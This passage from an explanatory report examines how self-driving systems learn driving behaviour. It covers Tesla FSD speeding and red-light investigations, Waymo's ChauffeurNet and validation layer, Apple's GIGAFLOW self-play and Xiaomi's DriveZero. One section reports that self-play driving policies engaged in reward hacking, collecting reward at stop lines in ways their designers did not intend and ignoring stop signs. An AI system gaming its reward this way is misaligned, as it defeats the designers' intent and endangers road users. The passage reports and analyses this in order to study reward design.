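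As of early December 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the investigation, moved it to the next stage or published a conclusion. In 2026 it upgraded a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. Electrek reported at the time that the traffic-violation investigation was still running.

### Finding the cause of a violation

A car that breaks a traffic law may have copied people, misread the road, or done what its designers or user told it to. The timelines NHTSA requested would help identify a misreading. If the car classified a red light as green, the error began in perception. If it classified the light correctly and drove on anyway, investigators need another explanation.

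Investigators could check whether a violation was a design choice by repeating the drive with different settings and looking for a sharp cut-off like the one in the rolling-stop rule. For evidence of imitation, they would need the training data, to see how often people did the same thing in similar situations in the clips that Tesla kept. The best test would be to retrain the network without those clips and see whether the violation became less common while the car's perception stayed equally good.

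By these standards, the behavior in the red-light reports seems less likely than the rolling stop to be a habit copied from human drivers. Many drivers go through a light that has just changed, but few stop at a red light and then set off before it turns green, and Tesla's graders would presumably reject a clip of someone doing so. The cluster of reports in Joppa also suggests something unusual about that intersection, such as confusing signals or an error in the map.

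Imitation could still contribute, because a network can learn the wrong rule from drivers who obey the law. Cars in neighbouring lanes often start moving together when a light changes. A network might learn to go when the car beside it goes, and then run a red light when only the turning lane has a green arrow, even if no driver in its training data made that mistake. Removing bad drivers from the data wouldn't fix this shortcut, which is similar to the copycat problem.

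A Belgian test shows how hard it is to tell from outside why a car speeds. Johanna.be, a pedestrian and cyclist safety group, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested, averaging 44 km/h. The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed the limit as 50 km/h.

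If the car was acting on the 50 km/h limit, its speed was legal according to the information it had, and the fault was in how it combined signs with other data. But it might also have driven at 44 km/h if it had learned how fast people usually drive on such streets. In a system that runs largely on one network, the limit on the screen may not determine the speed. Tesla could distinguish these explanations by running the same network on the same streets with the correct limit and comparing the speeds.

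Outsiders usually can't do any of this. Tesla doesn't appear to have published its training clips, its instructions to graders or the share of clips they reject. None of the 11 questions in NHTSA's information request mentions training data, though Tesla's answer to the one about software changes might reveal some information about it. The public may not see Tesla's answers. In the visibility investigation, Tesla asked for one entire response to be kept confidential, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

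### Keeping up with traffic

Tesla doesn't regard all speeding as a fault. One of the exemptions it requested in Europe would let the car exceed the detected speed limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026, and Belgium and a few other countries followed.

The argument for driving as other people do is that a car moving much slower than traffic can be a hazard, and people find familiar behaviour easier to predict. Tesla also argues that rigid rules can prevent safe manoeuvres that the network has learned. The Belgian test offers some support for learning from people, since Johanna.be found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to.

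To support the exemption, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when its cars exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. It was faster than all of them in about 0.1% of cases, presumably one of the 708.

However, the study selected moments when the car exceeded the limit it had detected. It wouldn't include a car that does 44 km/h in a 30 zone after detecting a limit of 50, so it probably misses the kind of speeding that Johanna.be found. Matching traffic is also no reason to speed on an empty street. And if enough cars match the speed of traffic, others will match theirs, which makes it harder for a town to slow traffic down.

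The difference matters most around pedestrians. Suppose a child steps out 14 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, the car stops just short of the child. At 44 km/h, it travels 12 metres before it starts braking and hits the child at about 40 km/h.

Claims Journal reports that several EU countries, including Sweden, have expressed concern about FSD's speeding. The European Transport Safety Council has questioned whether FSD can follow traffic rules that differ between countries. Koopman's objection to the rolling stop also applies to learned habits. People who roll through a stop sign or speed past a school rely on having noticed everyone nearby, but a car that copies them relies on its cameras, which may fail in different situations than a human driver would.

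Tesla's best reply is its collision data. Drivers using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than drivers of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so people may be using FSD where driving is easier. The FSD rate also depends on the person supervising the system, who can prevent some of its collisions, whereas a manual driver has no supervisor. If FSD alone would cause twice as many major collisions per mile as a human driver, but the person supervising it prevented 80% of them, the recorded rate would be 60% lower than for manual driving, which is within Tesla's range.

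Tesla's driverless taxis have no driver at the wheel to correct them, and a petition alleges that some have been speeding near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the petition, which the agency received on 23 September 2026. The petition concerns an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab taxis and links to three videos. NHTSA counts four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. On 9 October it opened a file to decide whether to investigate, and that decision is due around 21 January 2027, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

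Even if the videos are accurate, they won't show whether a car copied human drivers, missed a sign or deliberately kept pace with traffic. Many school-zone speed limits apply only at certain times, so a car could also read the sign correctly and misjudge whether the limit was in force.

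## Waymo, GIGAFLOW and DriveZero: safety penalties and training without demonstrations

A developer who doesn't want a car to pick up people's bad habits can penalise some kinds of bad driving during training. Waymo's researchers published an early version of this approach in 2018. A more drastic option is to stop using human driving as a model and let the car learn by trial and error in simulation, which teams at Apple and the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi have since tried.

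### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of driving. A separate perception system gave the network simple pictures of the scene from above instead of camera images. These pictures showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, other road users and the car's own past positions. One picture showed the intended route. From these the network produced a path for the car to follow.

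The route picture specifies where the car should go, as Codevilla and colleagues' commands do, but in more detail. But when a parked car partly blocked a narrow street, the car trained by imitation still got stuck behind it or hit it, although there was room to edge past. Bansal and colleagues blamed compounding error and made two main changes.

The first was to disturb the recordings. The team moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point to the original end. This gave the network examples of returning to its lane. Each disturbed example counted for a tenth of a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to weave. Some of the new paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the team kept them on purpose.

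Imitating a crash would be worse than useless without the second change, which was to add penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty for one future moment is:

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y)

The picture is W pixels wide and H pixels high. B is the network's estimate of the probability that the car will cover a given pixel, and O is 1 if another road user will be there and 0 if not. If the network estimates a 30% probability that the car will cover each of 50 pixels where a cyclist will be, the sum is 15. A path that stays clear of everyone scores zero. Other terms discourage leaving the road and encourage progress.

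The finished ChauffeurNet system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Its collision penalty is the same whoever made the recordings, so it doesn't depend on how much risk those drivers accepted. However, the penalty applies only when the car overlaps with something. Passing a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare incurs almost no penalty, so the car still learns how much room to leave by imitating the recorded drivers.

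The penalty also assumes that everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Bansal and colleagues thought merging, where drivers respond to each other, might need reinforcement learning with simulated human traffic.

### Adding a reward to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers combined imitation and reinforcement learning to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation trained the policy to drive as people had, and a simple reward discouraged failures that the recordings hardly covered.

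They then sorted the test situations by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy situations, which were common in the training data. In the hardest ones, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. This makes sense, because ordinary recordings contain few dangerous situations to copy.

A 38% reduction leaves 62% of the failures. The two training signals can also conflict. If the recorded drivers follow too closely but almost never crash, imitation teaches the car to tailgate and a reward based on crashes rarely corrects it. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and therefore how far the car may depart from human habits for the sake of safety.

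### Waymo's current system

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a small number of large models that learn from data, along with reinforcement learning in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. A separate AI system, the Critic, checks the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, for undesirable driving. This includes breaches of safety and traffic law, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking.

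On the car, an independent validation layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is a limit rather than a penalty, because the car can't break it to save time. If the main system had learned from people to roll through stop signs, the validation layer could still prevent this, provided Waymo had included complete stops among its checks.

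The validation layer can't settle choices between lawful paths, such as how small a gap to accept when merging. The Critic may evaluate some of these choices, but people at Waymo have to decide what it should flag. The layer is also an AI system and can make mistakes.

Waymo reports that its safety data show its cars are making roads safer. Even if their crash rate is very low, we can't tell from it which training method is responsible, because the cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and the validation layer may catch many of the planner's errors. Waymo could test the training method by running otherwise identical cars with differently trained planners on the same streets and counting how often the validation layer had to intervene.

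A crash record also misses most bad habits. Rolling through an empty junction almost never causes a crash, so a car could do it every day without visibly affecting the record.

### GIGAFLOW: learning from copies of itself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy without any recordings of people driving. The policy learned by *self-play*, interacting with copies of itself. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 simulated worlds, and a single neural network controls nearly everything that moves. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. This cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total.

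Each simulated driver gets a random destination and up to three points to pass on the way. It also gets its own reward function, with weights that the simulator draws at random. These are some of them, on a scale where reaching a destination or a point on the way earns 1:

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
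| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | 0 to 0.1 at each step |

The policy receives its own weights as an input, but not other drivers' weights or destinations. Because their weights differ, some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Like real drivers, they all have to cope with neighbours whose intentions they can't observe. An engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

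This removes the difficulty at the junction where every recorded driver turned. To teach a car to go straight on, the designer gives it a destination straight ahead. The designer also sets the car's attitude to risk directly, though working out what a given weight means takes some arithmetic.

GIGAFLOW discounts later rewards by 0.1% per 0.3-second step. If a car could reach its destination almost at once, waiting 10 seconds would therefore reduce its reward by about 0.033 points. In a collision at 10 metres per second, the least cautious driver loses 1 point and the most cautious loses 4. If nothing else mattered, the least cautious driver would accept a 3.3% chance of crashing to save 10 seconds, and the most cautious would accept a 0.8% chance.

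Either would be unacceptable on a real road. The trained policy crashes far less often than you would expect from these numbers, probably because a skilled driver who knows where everyone is rarely has to choose between safety and time. But when the policy did have to choose, the weights would affect its decision.

Such a reward can encourage drivers to run red lights. A driver who loses 0.1 points for running one gains by doing so if the wait is longer than about 32 seconds and the road is clear. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in their simulator to 10 seconds, so drivers with a substantial penalty never had a reason to run one. They found that the policy also waited at the much longer red lights in other simulators, although its reward function would have favoured running them.

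The researchers tested the policy in three simulators it hadn't trained in, and it beat the best earlier systems in all three. In nuPlan, which rebuilds traffic scenes from real recordings, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers watched each one and concluded that nine were unavoidable because of faults in the data, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car, and two came from other vehicles running lights. In Waymax, Waymo's simulator, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five.

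These scores depend on what each simulator counts. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score includes no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress, so a policy can raise its score by running them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out this conflict. A high nuPlan score is therefore poor evidence of lawful driving.

With the weights set for safety, the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of itself. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. However, the simulated cars didn't have to interpret camera images, and the only other drivers they had to avoid were equally careful copies.

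### Driving among people

Cars that learn together may develop habits that work only with each other. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that maximises its reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, *SPACeR* gives the policy extra reward for behaving as a model of human driving would predict.

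Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to prevent overconfidence by making some of the simulated drivers unreliable. Up to 5% sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. People drive badly in many ways that the designers didn't include. They also follow conventions, such as waving someone through, that there is no particular reason to expect among copies of a policy.

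A separate group built on GIGAFLOW's ideas with a different simulator, hoping to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the group's policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. The policies ignored stop signs, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and collected reward at traffic-light stop lines in ways the designers hadn't intended, which is known as *reward hacking*. They did almost always turn from the correct lane in the test scenarios, and they got through intersections without collisions. The researchers name scale, reward design and limited visibility as the main remaining challenges.

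*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained on different numbers of maps, with and without demonstrations to keep them close to human behaviour. Policies trained on 100 maps without demonstrations caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among rule-based cars. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without demonstrations reduced it to 3.8%, so variety in the roads mattered much more than the demonstrations.

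Using demonstrations this way again raises the question of whose driving to copy. The problem is smaller, though, because a developer can watch 30 minutes of driving and check that the driver was suitably careful, which nobody can do with millions of customers' clips.

### DriveZero: copying a driver that never copied anyone

Xiaomi's system uses recordings of real traffic but doesn't imitate the human driver. In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher model called DriveRL by trial and error. The teacher receives the exact positions of nearby road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights. It was trained in simulations built from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. In half of them, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other half, most followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

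The recordings still influenced training. The teacher's goals were places the recorded driver had reached a few seconds later, sometimes shifted to the middle of a nearby lane, and the surrounding traffic also came from human drivers. The teacher learned on its own how to reach those goals.

Its reward at each step is:

r = h + (1 − d)(g + (1/110) × q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆)

h is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if that event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for lane keeping, staying centred, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision and keeping to the speed limit. A run has 110 steps, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 point from these scores.

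Multiplying the scores makes it hard for several good ones to make up for a bad one. Six scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.53, while five perfect scores and a zero for speed give zero. However, the overall reward still adds this product to the goal bonus and the penalties, so the designers had to choose how many points each was worth.

After training, the teacher can also search for a better action while it drives. It samples alternatives to its preferred action, simulates each for five steps and switches only if one looks better by a set margin. With this search, it averaged 93.57 out of 100 on nuPlan:

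| Test scenes | Other vehicles | Recorded human path | Teacher | Teacher with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 | 94.53 |
| Test14-hard | Replayed | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 | 95.12 |
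| Average | | 83.08 | 93.01 | 93.57 |

With replayed traffic, the teacher with search averages 94.20 and the recorded human path 91.17, a lead of about three points. The teacher's lead in the overall average is about ten points, but that average includes tests with reactive traffic, which are unfair to the human. In those tests, the simulator replays the person's path exactly while the other vehicles do something new, so the replayed driver can't brake for a car that wasn't there during the original drive.

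The teacher can't drive from cameras alone, so He and colleagues trained a second network, DriveZero, to copy its paths from camera images. DriveZero proposes 64 paths for each scene, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's. Different proposals can therefore specialise in different manoeuvres, which avoids averaging a left turn and a right turn. Another part of the network then scores the proposals and picks one.

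Copying the teacher's paths to the recorded destinations worked slightly worse than copying people. On NAVSIM, a test based on short plans in recorded scenes, a smaller version of the network scored 93.61 with the teacher's paths and 93.92 with human paths. But the teacher can also be given a different destination in the same scene, and adding these examples raised the score to 94.41.

That is direct, if modest, evidence that it helps to have a demonstrator who can drive to several destinations from the same starting point.

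The full-size version, trained with additional simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM against 94.8 for the human drivers. The parts of the score tell a less flattering story:

| Measure | Human drivers | DriveZero with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to a possible collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
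| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero won by making more progress, but it did worse than people on all three safety measures. Whether this counts as better driving depends on how much danger a person would accept for the extra progress, and the benchmark's designers chose how to weigh the two. He et al. show scenes in which the road was clear and DriveZero moved off, but the human hesitated or stayed stopped. The human may have been slow, or may have had a reason that the recording doesn't show.

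DriveZero also set a record of 46.6 on HUGSIM, a simulator that generates camera images in response to the car's actions. The previous best was 38.5. However, DriveZero completed an average of only 54.5% of its routes. Xiaomi has used the teacher on real roads in a small fleet, with other software supplying the positions and map. The team turned on self-play for that version because rule-based and replayed vehicles don't respond as real drivers do. Xiaomi has demonstrated the system on a crowded city road, which shows that the approach can work outside a simulator but doesn't show how often it fails.

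### Reward mistakes and imitation mistakes

Designers who train without demonstrations have to write a good reward function, and they have often failed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers pay too little attention to reward design, and that the right balance between aims can depend on the region, the weather and the type of road.

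DriveRL's reward has a similar gap, because it contains no penalty for running red lights. He and colleagues tested one in separate experiments. The penalty cut the share of scenes in which the policy ran a light and the human driver didn't from 3.88% to 2.03%. It also lowered all six nuPlan scores, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, so a team concerned only with its leaderboard position would have left it out.

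The reward may also wrongly penalise leaving the road more than hitting someone. The penalty for a collision is 1 point, while the penalty for leaving the road has a base value of 2 and varies with speed. On the base values alone, a car that could avoid hitting someone only by swerving onto an empty verge would lose fewer points by staying on the road and hitting them. Speed might reverse this ranking, and such choices may be rare, but the mistake is easy to make when each penalty looks sensible by itself.

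Imitation fails differently from training on a reward, because a policy that copies people picks up their unwanted habits, such as rolling through stop signs, as well as their unwritten rules. A policy trained on a reward has no incentive to follow a rule that the reward leaves out, unless following it happens to increase the reward. The Tartu policies ignore stop signs, which would be very strange in a car that had learned from people, who at least slow down.

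Mistakes in a reward function are easier to trace and correct than mistakes a car learns by imitating human drivers, as the case of Tesla and stop signs illustrates. Anyone with the reward function can see that it has no penalty for running red lights, and the team can add one and measure the result. But someone first has to notice the omission, and they won't find it from simulator results if the simulator doesn't score red lights.

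Correcting the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. With the red-light penalty, the policy still ran lights in about one in 50 scenes where the human driver had obeyed them. The score was still a sum, so other terms may sometimes have outweighed the penalty, or the policy may not have learned to stop reliably. Ruling out the first explanation requires a limit, or a separate check like Waymo's.
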